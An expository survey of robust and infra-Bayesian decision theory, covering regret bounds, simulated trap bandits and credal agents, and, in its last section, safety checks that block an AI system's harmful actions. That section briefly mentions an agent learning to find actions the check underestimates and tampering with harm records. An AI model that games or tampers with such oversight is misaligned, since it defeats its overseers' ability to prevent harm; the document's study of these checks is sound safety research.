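Suppose a courier has 10,000 deliveries to make and can take the river road or the hill road for each one. A delivery is worth 1 if it is on time and 0 if it is late. The river's banks are either sound or weak, and she doesn't know which. Her chance of being on time also depends on weather and traffic, which she can't predict.

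| Hypothesis | Chance of being on time, river road | Chance of being on time, hill road | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound banks | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.6 (river road) |
| Weak banks | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5 (hill road) |

If she merged the two hypotheses into one credal set, applied maxmin and never narrowed the set, she would always take the hill road, because its worst chance is 0.3 and the river road's is 0.2. If the banks are sound, she could then make 3,000 fewer deliveries than the river road guarantees.

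She does better by keeping the hypotheses separate and starting with the more favourable one. She takes the river road until her on-time deliveries fall more than 200 below 60% of her trips, then switches permanently to the hill road.

If the banks are sound, each river trip has at least a 0.6 chance of being on time. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that she ever falls 200 short is then at most about 1 in 3,000. A mistaken switch loses her at most 3,000 deliveries, so her expected regret is at most about 1.

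If the banks are weak, *V*\* is 0.5. The next table gives her approximate regret when the river road has the same chance on every trip and the hill road is at its worst.

| Chance on the river road | River trips before she switches | Regret against *V*\* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 500 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 4,000 | −200 |
| 0.65 | She never switches | −1,500 |

Nature can't raise her regret much above 150 by varying the chance from trip to trip. Even the worst trip, with a chance of 0.2, loses her 0.3 of a delivery and reduces her margin of 200 by 0.4. For other values of *T*, a margin of 2√*T* keeps her regret to at most about 1.5√*T*.

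In the last row, the courier benefits from a mild environment. Chances of 0.65 on the river road and 0.5 on the hill road lie within the credal sets of both hypotheses, so both count as true. Her low regret under the sound-banks hypothesis therefore ensures that she earns about 0.6 per delivery rather than 0.5, even if she never finds out whether the banks are weak. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) makes the general point that an agent with low regret under every hypothesis earns, on average, at least about as much as the best guarantee given by any true hypothesis.

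### The best choice in hindsight

Regret against *V*\* is a lenient measure. Suppose the chance of being on time is always 0.6 on the river road and 0.8 on the hill road, which is possible if the banks are sound. The courier stays on the river road and has no regret against *V*\*, but she makes 2,000 fewer on-time deliveries than she would have on the hill road.

Another standard benchmark is the best single option in hindsight. An algorithm called Exp3 chooses at random and shifts its probabilities towards options that have given high rewards. When there are only a few options, its total reward falls short of the best single option's by an amount of order √*T*, even if nature varies the rewards from round to round. The best option in hindsight yields at least *V*\* per round in expectation, so Exp3 also has low regret against *V*\*. The courier could therefore use Exp3 without any hypotheses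 about the river. But its guarantee gets weaker as the number of options grows, and many problems have infinitely many.

In problems with several steps, the options are whole policies, and their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, each episode might be a lock with 20 two-way switches, where only one of the 2<sup>20</sup> settings opens the lock and earns a reward. Nature scrambles what the agent sees along the way, so she can't learn the switches one at a time. If the correct setting never changes, the best policy in hindsight opens the lock in every episode, but the agent may need about a million episodes to find that policy.

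*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) proves a result of this kind for Markov games, which are MDPs with two players. An opponent whose actions are hidden plays the same part as nature in a robust MDP. With *H* steps per episode and *K* episodes, regret against the best policy in hindsight can be at least of order

$$\min\{\sqrt{2^H K},\,K\}.$$

With 20 steps, this grows in proportion to *K* for about the first million episodes. According to *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022), seeing the opponent's actions doesn't remove the difficulty, even if the opponent uses only a limited number of policies.

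Measuring regret against the worst-case value avoids this result. If the rules let nature change the lock's setting in every episode, even someone who knew the rules could guarantee almost nothing, so an agent who never opens the lock has almost no regret. Learning becomes manageable because the agent no longer has to match a player who knew the setting.

### Infinitely many options

Kosoy's main example is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. In a simplified version, residents drive to either the beach or the cinema. The expected total number of trips is fixed but unknown, and nobody can predict how the trips will be split between the two. An ordinary bandit with fixed distributions doesn't fit, because this split can change from day to day. Methods that allow the rewards to vary usually require the reward to depend on the option in some regular way, but drivers might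 suddenly change their habits when a red light exceeds a certain length.

Kosoy's algorithm keeps a list of hypotheses that are still plausible. It picks the one with the highest guarantee and plays that hypothesis's best option until the average outcome rules out a substantial part of the list. Like the courier, it is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what nature will do under that hypothesis.

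Kosoy proves that the algorithm's regret against *V*\* is of order √*T*, apart from logarithmic factors, under four assumptions:

- each credal set restricts only the expected outcome;
- the restrictions are linear equations, such as "beach trips and cinema trips add up to θ";
- the unknown numbers enter these equations linearly;
- the reward is a convex function of the outcome and does not change too steeply.

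The bound also grows with the square of the number of unknown parameters. It gets worse if the equations describe a plane that barely cuts into the space of possible outcomes, because a small error in the equations can then greatly change which outcomes seem possible. Kosoy gives examples showing that any bound of this form must depend on the angle between the plane and that space. Regret grows only with the logarithm of *T* if there is a clear enough gap between the best option's worst case and every other option's best case.

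The restriction to equations matters because inequalities can make learning much slower. Under a hypothesis such as "this option pays at least 0.6", the agent can't tell from good results how high the guarantee is, and bad results rule out only hypotheses with a higher guarantee for that option. This wasn't a problem with two roads, but with a continuous range of options the agent may have to search nearly all of it. Kosoy gives a family of examples, where the options are directions in *D*-dimensional space, in which inequalities can force regret to grow at least as fast as *T* to the power (*D* − 3)/(*D* − 1). With 21 dimensions the power is 0.9, so the average loss per round falls very slowly.

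### Hypotheses as bettors

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory beyond linear equations. They define a coefficient that measures how much an agent might be losing under hypotheses that her choices barely let her distinguish from her current predictions. The coefficient depends on how large a discrepancy she overlooks. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power of this discrepancy, and she can predict well enough, her regret can grow like *T* to a power below 1. If it shrinks more slowly than every power, no method can achieve such a rate.

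She can't make these predictions by ordinary Bayesian updating, because a credal set doesn't give an outcome a single probability. Appel and Kosoy instead use a prediction market in which each hypothesis bets only when the market's prediction lies outside its credal set. The algorithm chooses the prediction so that the hypotheses' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A true hypothesis gains from its bets on average, but its wealth can't exceed that total, so the prediction can't stay far outside the true credal set for long. With a million hypotheses and a 1% chance of failure, the total error is at most about 19 on their scale, however many rounds there are.

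The market also needs a pessimist, which bets that rewards will be lower than predicted. Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from some option, the option actually yields 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is within the true credal set, so the true hypothesis never bets against it, and without the pessimist the agent might keep overestimating that option. In the linear case, this approach improves Kosoy's bound from quadratic to linear in the number of unknown parameters.

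### Robust MDPs with repeated episodes

An episode of a robust MDP can also count as one round. The agent's option is her policy for the episode, and the outcome is everything that happens during it. Let *H* be the number of steps in an episode, *S* the number of states, *A* the number of actions and *T* the number of episodes. Appel and Kosoy obtain regret against the worst-case value of order

$$H\sqrt{S^3AT}, \quad\text{compared with}\quad H^2\,(SAT^2)^{1/3}$$

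in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, ignoring logarithmic factors. They limit the total reward in an episode, which accounts for one of the two factors of *H* in the earlier bound.

With rewards on the same scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is better than the earlier one only when the number of episodes *T* exceeds *S*<sup>7</sup>*A*. With ten states and two actions, that is 20 million episodes. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also not computationally efficient, so their result mainly improves what we know about how much data the problem requires.

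In these robust MDPs, nature sees the agent's action before choosing a distribution. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, study games in which both players move at once, so the agent can gain by randomising, like the traveller who tossed a coin between two roads. The benchmark allows for this. Their regret is of order *H*<sup>3/2</sup>*S*√(*AK*) for *K* episodes, where *S* is the total number of states across all steps. They also use a more demanding benchmark than the value of the game, based at each state only on the ways the opponent actually played there. If the opponent's policy never changes, this benchmark becomes the best policy in hindsight.

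Earlier methods for these games learn separately at each state from past losses, and Liu and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Suppose a million episodes all pass through a state where the loss is 0 in the first 990,000 episodes and 1 in each of the last 10,000. By the end, the average loss there is only 0.01. The agent uses such averages as estimates when she chooses actions earlier in an episode. Over the last 10,000 episodes, these estimates add up to at most 100, while she loses 10,000. Forgetting old data sooner would help here but would make the estimates noisier when the opponent is stable. Liu and colleagues prove that, for one of these earlier methods, the worst-case regret against the value of the game grows at least like *K*<sup>2/3</sup>.

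Their own algorithm compares tables that predict the loss from every state. With 20 states, ten steps and 1,000 episodes, their construction allows up to about 10<sup>80</sup> tables, so nobody could run it as it stands.

### Growing an ellipsoid

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time method for one linear case. The options and the outcomes each form a ball, meaning a solid sphere in any number of dimensions. The reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the option to the expected outcome. As in Kosoy's earlier work, the solution set must not be nearly tangent to the outcome ball.

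The first, simpler method has regret of order *T*<sup>2/3</sup> against *V*\*. It combines an option *x* and an average outcome *y* into one vector, (1, *x*, *y*). Under the true hypothesis, all the possible vectors lie in a flat space through the origin, such as a plane in three dimensions. The agent doesn't know this space, so she keeps an ellipsoid that approximates the part of it she has seen. The ellipsoid starts as a tiny ball around the origin and becomes long in the directions she has observed, while staying thin in the others.

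She plays in blocks of *n* rounds and keeps to one option throughout each block:

1. For each option, she treats an average outcome as possible if the combined vector lies inside the ellipsoid.
2. If some option has no possible outcome under this test, she tries it. Otherwise, she picks the option whose worst possible outcome is best.
3. After the block, she averages the outcomes. If the new vector lies outside the ellipsoid, she enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Otherwise, she leaves it unchanged.

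The ellipsoid usually leaves out some outcomes that nature could produce, so her estimates of the worst case tend to be optimistic. If a block's average falls inside the ellipsoid, her reward was at least as good as her estimate. Averages over *n* rounds have an error of order 1/√*n*, so she loses about √*n* in such a block compared with *V*\*, and about *T*/√*n* over all blocks of this kind.

If the average falls outside, her regret in that block may be as large as *n*. But each enlargement multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at least √2, and the vectors have a limited length, so the average falls outside only about log *n* times. Her total regret is therefore of order *n* + *T*/√*n*, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best block length is *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. With a million rounds, each block has 10,000 rounds and both terms are about 10,000.

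In the improved method, the agent checks the average after every round instead of waiting for a full block, and stops as soon as it lies too far outside the ellipsoid for the number of observations so far. She also scores options differently, by penalizing outcomes outside the ellipsoid instead of ruling them out. These changes lower the regret to order √*T*, or about 1,000 for a million rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms. No method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, which have a lower bound of order √*T*. Kosoy and Pathak report that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement from *T*<sup>2/3</sup> to √*T* using their notes.

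### Where efficient learning stops

Small changes to this case make it NP-hard. One is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list. This affects most of the credal sets described so far, which are sets of distributions over finite lists. The problem may still be easy with only two or three outcomes.

The problem also becomes NP-hard if the options form a general polytope (a shape with flat faces) or if the equations contain products of the option, the outcome and the unknown parameters. If the options form a simplex, however, the agent only needs to consider its corners, and Exp3 works.

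In all these hard cases, finding the best option is NP-hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which planning is easy but learning is still hard, so a fast planner isn't enough for efficient learning. These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out fast methods for many practical problems, but such methods would need structure that the general problem lacks.

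### Mistakes the agent cannot undo

The regret bounds also assume that at least one hypothesis is true throughout the game. If the courier switches to the hill road and a landslide then lowers its chance to 0.1, neither of her hypotheses holds and the bounds no longer apply. Low regret also doesn't mean a good result. If the true hypothesis guarantees almost nothing, an agent can earn almost nothing and still have no regret against *V*\*.

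A more serious limit for many decisions is that the agent must be able to recover from her mistakes. In a robust bandit, the same options return after every round, and in an episodic MDP, each episode starts over. The conservation group can't start over if it makes a mistake with its tigers.

Suppose one of two wells is fatally poisoned. Someone who knew which well was safe could drink from it every day and earn 1 each time. A learner who has to drink on the first day has at least a 50% chance of dying under at least one of the two hypotheses. Her expected regret against *V*\* under that hypothesis is at least *T*/2, so no learning method can make her average regret per day approach zero under both.

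Optimism can add to the danger when a safe option exists. The courier may take 500 bad trips on the river road before she switches. Under the √*T* bound, the lost deliveries count as a small loss for what she learns. That bound would be the wrong way to judge her method if a single failed trip could wash her van into the river.

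## The trap bandit: simulated agents with a prior and with a set

Several researchers have used simulations to compare set-based agents with Bayesian ones in particular worlds. Regret bounds limit how much a learning method can lose but don't provide this comparison. Aryal and colleagues wrote what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning program and tested it on a bandit with a hidden trap.

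### A better arm that may be a trap

One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, each pull of the better arm has a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agent starts with a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a single probability to this. Both agents start out considering each arm equally likely to be the better one.

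The published results are consistent with a 0.01 chance of catastrophe per pull and a game of 100 rounds. With these figures, a pull of the better arm is worth 0.7 in a safe world and 0.7 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.3 in a risky one. The worse arm is worth 0.3 in both. Regret is how much less the agent can expect to earn than someone who knows which world they are in. Each pull of the better arm in a risky world therefore adds 9.6 to regret, whether or not the catastrophe happens, and each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4.

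| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior that the world is risky | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 144 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 0.650 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 0.075 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 0.645 |
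| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 40 | 0 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 0.015 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 0.015 |

A greedy agent always pulls the arm with the higher expected reward. An agent that uses Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior each round and acts as if it were true.

The infra-Bayesian agent values each arm at the lower of its expected rewards in the safe and risky worlds. The trap can only reduce a reward, so the risky world always gives the lower value, and the agent acts as if it were certain that the world is risky. It learns which arm gives a reward more often so that it can avoid that arm. The greedy Bayesian with a 99% prior on the risky world does the same, and the two agents have identical results. With a 1% prior, the Bayesian values the better arm at 0.6 and keeps pulling it until a catastrophe reveals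 the trap or the game ends.

The last three rows show how much the infra-Bayesian agent loses by being cautious. In a safe world, its regret of 39.6 means that it pulled the worse arm in 99 of 100 rounds and earned about 30 of a possible 70. Like the conservation group that always pays for patrols, it never collects the evidence that could show it is being too careful.

Medians leave out rare disasters, so averages are a fairer measure of this loss. If 1% of worlds are risky, the greedy Bayesian with a 1% prior should have an average regret of about 7 per game, most of it from the few risky worlds, while the infra-Bayesian agent should average about 39.

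### A prior of 10%

When 99% of worlds are risky, the odds implied by the Bayesian's 1% prior are off by a factor of almost 10,000. A person who was unsure about the trap might choose a more hedged prior, such as 10%. If *r* is the probability that the world is risky, the better arm is worth 0.7 − 10*r*, which is less than 0.3 whenever *r* is above 4%.

With a prior of 10%, the greedy Bayesian would avoid the better arm and match the infra-Bayesian agent's results, a median regret of 9.6 in mostly risky worlds and 39.6 in mostly safe ones. Lowering the agent's probability from 10% to 4% would take about 100 uneventful pulls of the better arm, so it would hardly ever switch to that arm within the game. The large differences in the table therefore depend on whether the prior is above or below 4%.

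The comparison is also uneven because only the Bayesian was given a false belief. The infra-Bayesian agent's set contains the true world and correctly specifies the size of the loss and that the trap is on the better arm. If the set had limited the probability of a risky world to 3%, the agent would have pulled the better arm too. The experiment shows that an agent can protect itself without choosing a prior for the risk. But a Bayesian, like the grower choosing a crop, only has to judge whether the risk is above or below the break-even point.

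The two agents would act differently if the penalty for a catastrophe were 100 instead of 1,000. The better arm would then be worth −0.3 in a risky world, so the infra-Bayesian agent would still avoid it. A Bayesian with a 10% prior would value it at 0.6 and pull it. If 10% of worlds really were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent would lose an average of 0.3 per round by avoiding the arm. Its caution doesn't depend on how likely the trap is, and it would stop avoiding the arm only if the penalty were below 40.

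Nearly everything in the table follows from this arithmetic, which limits what the simulation can show. The simulation confirms that the program works as intended, as does a separate test in which the infra-Bayesian agent, given a single distribution, made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian. It also measures how much an agent loses by being cautious under one set of payoffs. The value of the protection depends on how often people underestimate a real hazard this badly, which the simulation can't measure.

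The game also continues after a catastrophe, so the agent can learn from it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses "trap" only for an action with irrevocable consequences. It says that how an agent should act when there may be such traps is a big open question for both classical and infra-Bayesian theory.

### Arms with known limits

In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, an unknown mechanism resets the arms' reward probabilities every round. The probability stays between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 per round. Compared with someone who always knows the better arm, it loses at most 0.3 per round on average, which happens when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. An agent that pulls the first arm can lose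 0.5, when the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8.

Each Bayesian agent in this experiment was certain of one corner of the allowed range, and an agent certain of 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second would pull the first. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range would choose the second arm, as the infra-Bayesian agent does. They present the experiment as showing that a Bayesian's choice depends on a prior that the limits don't determine. This is true, but the second arm's range is the first arm's moved up by 0.1, so a Bayesian would need a particular reason to prefer the first.

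The infra-Bayesian agent keeps choosing the second arm even if the first pays more often for a long time. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an opponent might make the first arm look good and then lower its payoff once the agent switches. But an agent can allow for such an opponent and still learn, as the Exp3 algorithm does. If the arms' chances of paying stayed at 0.7 and 0.4 for 10,000 rounds, Exp3 would earn nearly 3,000 more than the infra-Bayesian agent, minus a few hundred lost while learning.

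They also tried a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the open box and $10 or nothing in the closed one. Their agent took only the closed box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, which is the best policy. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so there was no ambiguity. It succeeded because it judged each policy by how the predictor would respond to it.

### A shortcut through hazards

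The agents in these experiments face the same choice every round, whereas each move in the driving task from *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) changes the car's position. A shortcut to the goal takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, each with a 0.1 chance of a crash. It has an expected reward of 20.4 and ends in a crash about 27% of the time. A 26-step detour is always safe and has a reward of 14.

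The agents aren't given the chances of a crash and must plan from a fixed record of past crossings. One uses the observed crash frequencies and maximises expected reward. Another uses the same frequencies but maximises the average of the worst 10% of outcomes, so it is averse to risk but still treats its estimates as correct. A third also looks at the worst outcomes, but it keeps a credal set of crash probabilities for each cell. The set includes every probability that makes the record at least 0.15 times as likely as the best estimate does. It runs from 0 to 0.85 after one crossing without a crash, and from 0 to 0.09 after twenty such crossings.

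The credal agent never crashed, however few crossings the record contained. The second agent drove into the hazards when the record contained no crashes, because it then estimated the chance of a crash as zero. On a larger map, it took the shortcut with up to 67 observations of each hazard cell and became reliably safe only with 167. The agent that maximised expected reward crashed in about 27% of drives on the small map, but its average reward was 19.1, against 14 for the credal agent. The credal set therefore helped the agent avoid crashes, which it prioritised over average reward, but didn't improve that average.

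A prior would probably have helped in the same way. Suppose a Bayesian starts with a uniform prior over each cell's crash probability. After eight uneventful crossings, she puts the chance of a crash at 1/10 per cell, or 27% for the whole shortcut. After twenty, the chance for the shortcut falls to 13%. If she also cared only about the worst 10% of outcomes, she would take the detour in both cases. The experiment shows the danger of treating an estimate from little data as exact, and either a set or a prior can avoid that mistake.

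Löhr and colleagues also simulated a clinic that must decide whether to send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis incurs a loss of 20, and only about 6 of the 120 patients in the training data had an unusual form of it. Compared with a single estimated model, credal predictions reduced the average loss in the worst cases from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the overall average from 1.63 to 1.97. With 30 of the unusual cases in the training data, the single model's average loss in the worst cases fell to 7.4, against 6.5 for the credal predictions. The benefit of the set thus depended largely on how few of the unusual cases were in the training data.

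### Sets that shrink and sets that don't

The simulated surveillance aircraft of Choi and Li gathers its own data as it moves among 12 locations, each with one of three possible threats. They ran each planner 100 times for 2,000 steps, with these average results:

| Planner | Reward from observations | Detections | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of threats that shrinks with evidence | 5,882 | 39 | 9,861 |
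| Fixed set of all three threats | 1,488 | 90 | 191 |
| Most probable threat only | 6,780 | 241 | −7,782 |

The planner with the fixed set always used the safest sensor setting, which gathered little information. It was also detected more often than the planner with the shrinking set, which could switch to a better setting once it had identified the threat, so most of the benefit over a fixed set came from learning.

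At a new location, the planner that used only the most probable threat assigned equal probability to all three threats but planned as if one of them were certain. A full Bayesian planner would have averaged over all three and counted the chance of detection under the other two, so the table doesn't show whether a shrinking set is better than a prior. The unknown threats affected only the rewards in these runs, not the aircraft's movements, so the experiment didn't test a robust MDP with an uncertain transition kernel.

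*Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares robust and ordinary planning under uncertain transitions in three small models. In the worst case, the ordinary planner's long-run rewards per step were −2, −1 and 0.1, while the robust planner's were 0, −0.075 and 0.4. Only the robust planner was trying to maximise this worst case, so the results show how large the gap is in these models, not which objective is better.

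### A Bayesian without added caution

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger Bayesian agent in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Their agents learn from a fixed dataset before they can act. In a simple case, one option gives a reward half the time and the dataset contains no trials of the other. A conservative agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always picks the familiar option. The Bayesian agent briefly tries the unfamiliar one and keeps whichever seems better. It does slightly worse than the conservative agent if the unfamiliar option is bad, and much better if that option is good.

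Ni and colleagues then trained a Bayesian agent on 33 datasets from simulated robots. The agent represented its posterior with 100 learned models and maximised average reward across them. Its rivals were mostly conservative methods, which they relate to robust MDPs, although many use penalties instead of computing an exact worst case. In all four groups of tasks, the Bayesian agent's average score was lower than that of the best rival that also learned a model (80.1 against 83.6, 64.7 against 73.3, 21.1 against 28.1 and 28.8 against 64.9). It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with low-quality data. With medium-quality data, it was among the best on 5 of the 7 datasets that covered a moderate range of situations and 3 of the 15 that covered only a narrow range.

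The rivals differ from the Bayesian in many ways besides caution, so the clearest comparison is between versions of the same agent. Ni and colleagues tried progressively larger penalties for actions on which the 100 models disagreed. On the 12 tasks in the first group, the average score was 80.1 with no penalty, 80.4 with a moderate one and 57.4 with the largest. But on one dataset from a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues could find the best penalty for each dataset by comparing scores in the true environment, which an agent with only one attempt can't do.

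## Limiting the chance of harm from an AI system: a posterior or its worst plausible model

An AI system that helps run a power grid often gets only one attempt at a decision. Before the system switches off a line for repairs, a separate check can estimate the chance that doing so will cause harm, and block the action if the estimate is too high. But several models of the grid may fit the data and still disagree about what will happen.

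Suppose the check has four models, and harm means a blackout at a hospital.

| Model | Posterior probability | Chance of harm under the model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.9 |

A Bayesian check averages over the models, giving an estimate of 0.054. A check could instead use the worst model that is still plausible. If a plausible model must have at least a tenth of the leading model's posterior, models A to C qualify and the estimate is 0.3. If it must have at least a fifth, only A and B qualify and the estimate is 0.02.

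The second set is less cautious than the average. If the operators block every action with an estimate above 0.05, they block the repair when they use the average but allow it when they use the one-fifth rule. The average includes 0.018 from model D, which the set excludes.

The set also depends on the prior, sometimes more than the average does. If another engineer had given model C twice as much prior weight relative to the others, her average would be 0.072 instead of 0.054. Model C would also enter the set under the one-fifth rule, and her worst-case estimate would rise from 0.02 to 0.3. An engineer needs a full prior to form this set, whereas the grower got her interval for rain without one.

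### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use a set like this to guide everything an agent does. They object that earlier work on robust MDPs assumes approximate knowledge of every transition, which an agent could get only by visiting the failures it is supposed to avoid. Their agent has a prior over a list of world models, which may be infinite, and repeats four steps:

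1. It updates its posterior on everything it has seen.
2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until together they hold more than a share β of the posterior.
3. It finds the policy with the highest minimum expected reward over these models.
4. It either follows that policy or lets a mentor choose the action. The mentor can be a person or a policy that is known to be safe.

To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, and calculates the value this mentor would achieve in this world. It asks when this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or when that worst-case value is zero.

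The mentor helps the agent avoid mistakes it can't undo. An agent faced with a safe well and a poisoned one, for example, could watch a person who knows which is which. Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as high as that of the mentor's, while the probability that the agent asks the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also improve on the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 1/2, and the agent learns to favour the better action.

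Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. Let μ be the true environment and *w*(μ) its prior weight. Now consider a second model that is identical to μ until E happens, after which every reward is zero. No observation before E can separate the two, so the ratio of their weights, *c*, never changes. If β is high enough to keep the second model in the set, an action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then prefers any action with a positive worst case, and if there isn't one, it asks the mentor. The probability that it never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

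$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w(\mu)}.$$

The theorem requires only that some program can detect E within the computing limits that define the list of models, so nobody has to describe E to the agent or even be able to recognise it.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If *w*(μ) is 0.01 and *c* is 0.001, a 95% guarantee needs a β of 0.9999995. A designer wouldn't know either number. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the data raise the weight of the true model. If this weight reached 0.5, a β of 0.999975 would be enough. But *c* would stay at 0.001, because no data from before E can change it.

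The theorem also applies to good events, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid every unprecedented disaster of a certain complexity will also leave innovations of the same complexity to its mentor. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is tractable only when its class of models is very simple.

### From an average to a bound

In a talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio first proposed blocking an action whenever its average chance of harm under the posterior passed a threshold. He described a robot in front of two doors, with two theories that fit everything it has seen. Under one theory, people die if the robot goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. Under the other, the cake is on the left and nothing happens on the right. If the theories are equally likely and the robot picks one at random to believe, people die with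 a probability of 1/4. A robot that considers both theories goes right.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) replaces this average with the estimate of a cautious but plausible theory. Its first result assumes that all observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and uses the theory with the largest product of posterior and chance of harm. For the grid, the products are 0.006, 0.006, 0.024 and 0.018, so the method uses model C and reports 0.3. After enough data, the true chance of harm is no higher than the reported chance, because the true theory eventually has the highest posterior, and a theory with a lower posterior can have a larger product only if its chance of harm is higher.

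This guarantee applies only once the true theory leads. By then, the check could use the leading theory's estimate, which would be exactly right. The theorem gives no protection earlier, when caution is most needed.

Their second result holds from the start, and it allows observations to depend on the past, including the system's own actions. The check ranks the theories from highest posterior to lowest. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it, and reports the highest chance of harm among the theories it keeps. Let *P* be the prior probability of the true theory. If α is less than δ*P*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds the reported one.

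The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true theory's posterior does not rise on average when that theory generates the data. Suppose the theory's prior is 1/4, so the inverse starts at 4. For the posterior to fall to 1/80, the inverse must grow twentyfold, and a positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever growing that much. The true theory's posterior therefore has at least a 95% chance of staying above 1/80 forever. If it does, any α below 1/80 keeps the theory in the set, because the combined posterior is never more than 1.

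If each of the four grid models had a prior of 1/4, the check would report the following.

| α | Models kept | Reported chance of harm | Guaranteed probability that the bound holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A, B | 0.02 | 60% |
| 0.05 | A, B, C | 0.3 | 80% |
| 0.01 | A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 96% |

The earlier one-tenth rule included model C because 0.08 is more than a tenth of 0.6, but an α of 0.1 excludes it because 0.08 is less than a tenth of 0.98.

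The low estimate therefore has only a weak guarantee, while the estimate with the strong guarantee is high enough to block almost any repair. Like the confidence level in the tiger example, these percentages describe the method rather than this particular history. After this history, a Bayesian who trusted her prior would be 90% sure that A or B was correct. The guarantee also weakens as the list of theories grows. With 1,000 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee needs an α below 0.00005, which excludes very little.

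A set can still help when more data can't distinguish between theories. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when somebody records harm. While the records are accurate, both fit equally well and their relative weights never change. A small enough α will probably keep both in the set. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the check can block the first attempt to tamper. After a successful attempt, the records would favour the wrong theory.

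### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their checks on a simulated bandit with ten arms. Ten unknown binary digits determine the arms' average rewards, so there are 1,024 theories. An episode lasts at most 25 rounds. If a reward exceeds a certain limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so an agent that seeks high rewards also risks causing an explosion.

Over 10,000 episodes, the check with an α close to 0 rejected nearly every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With an α close to 1, the check rejected very few actions and the agent often died. With values in between, the check performed much like one that used the posterior average, though the agent sometimes died more often and earned less, and sometimes died less often and earned more. The theorem also guarantees nothing at these in-between values, because each theory has a prior of 1/1,024 and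 the guarantee is empty once α exceeds about 0.001.

The bound was correct more often than the theorem guarantees. But with a large α, it was usually too low for actions whose true chance of causing an explosion was 0.5, and correct mostly for less dangerous actions. The simulation therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the set to the average, although its setup favours the average in one respect, because the true theory is on the list and the agent can compute its posterior exactly.

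Nobody can do that for a realistic world. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to approximate the posterior, and note that finding the plausible set is much harder. They list several other unsolved problems. Simple theories may fit any amount of data and still class harmless actions as harmful. Someone has to translate the ordinary word "harm" into a variable with a probability. An agent might also learn to find actions whose danger the network underestimates. In 2025 Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop AI systems that explain and predict without acting on their own, as he had suggested in his talk.

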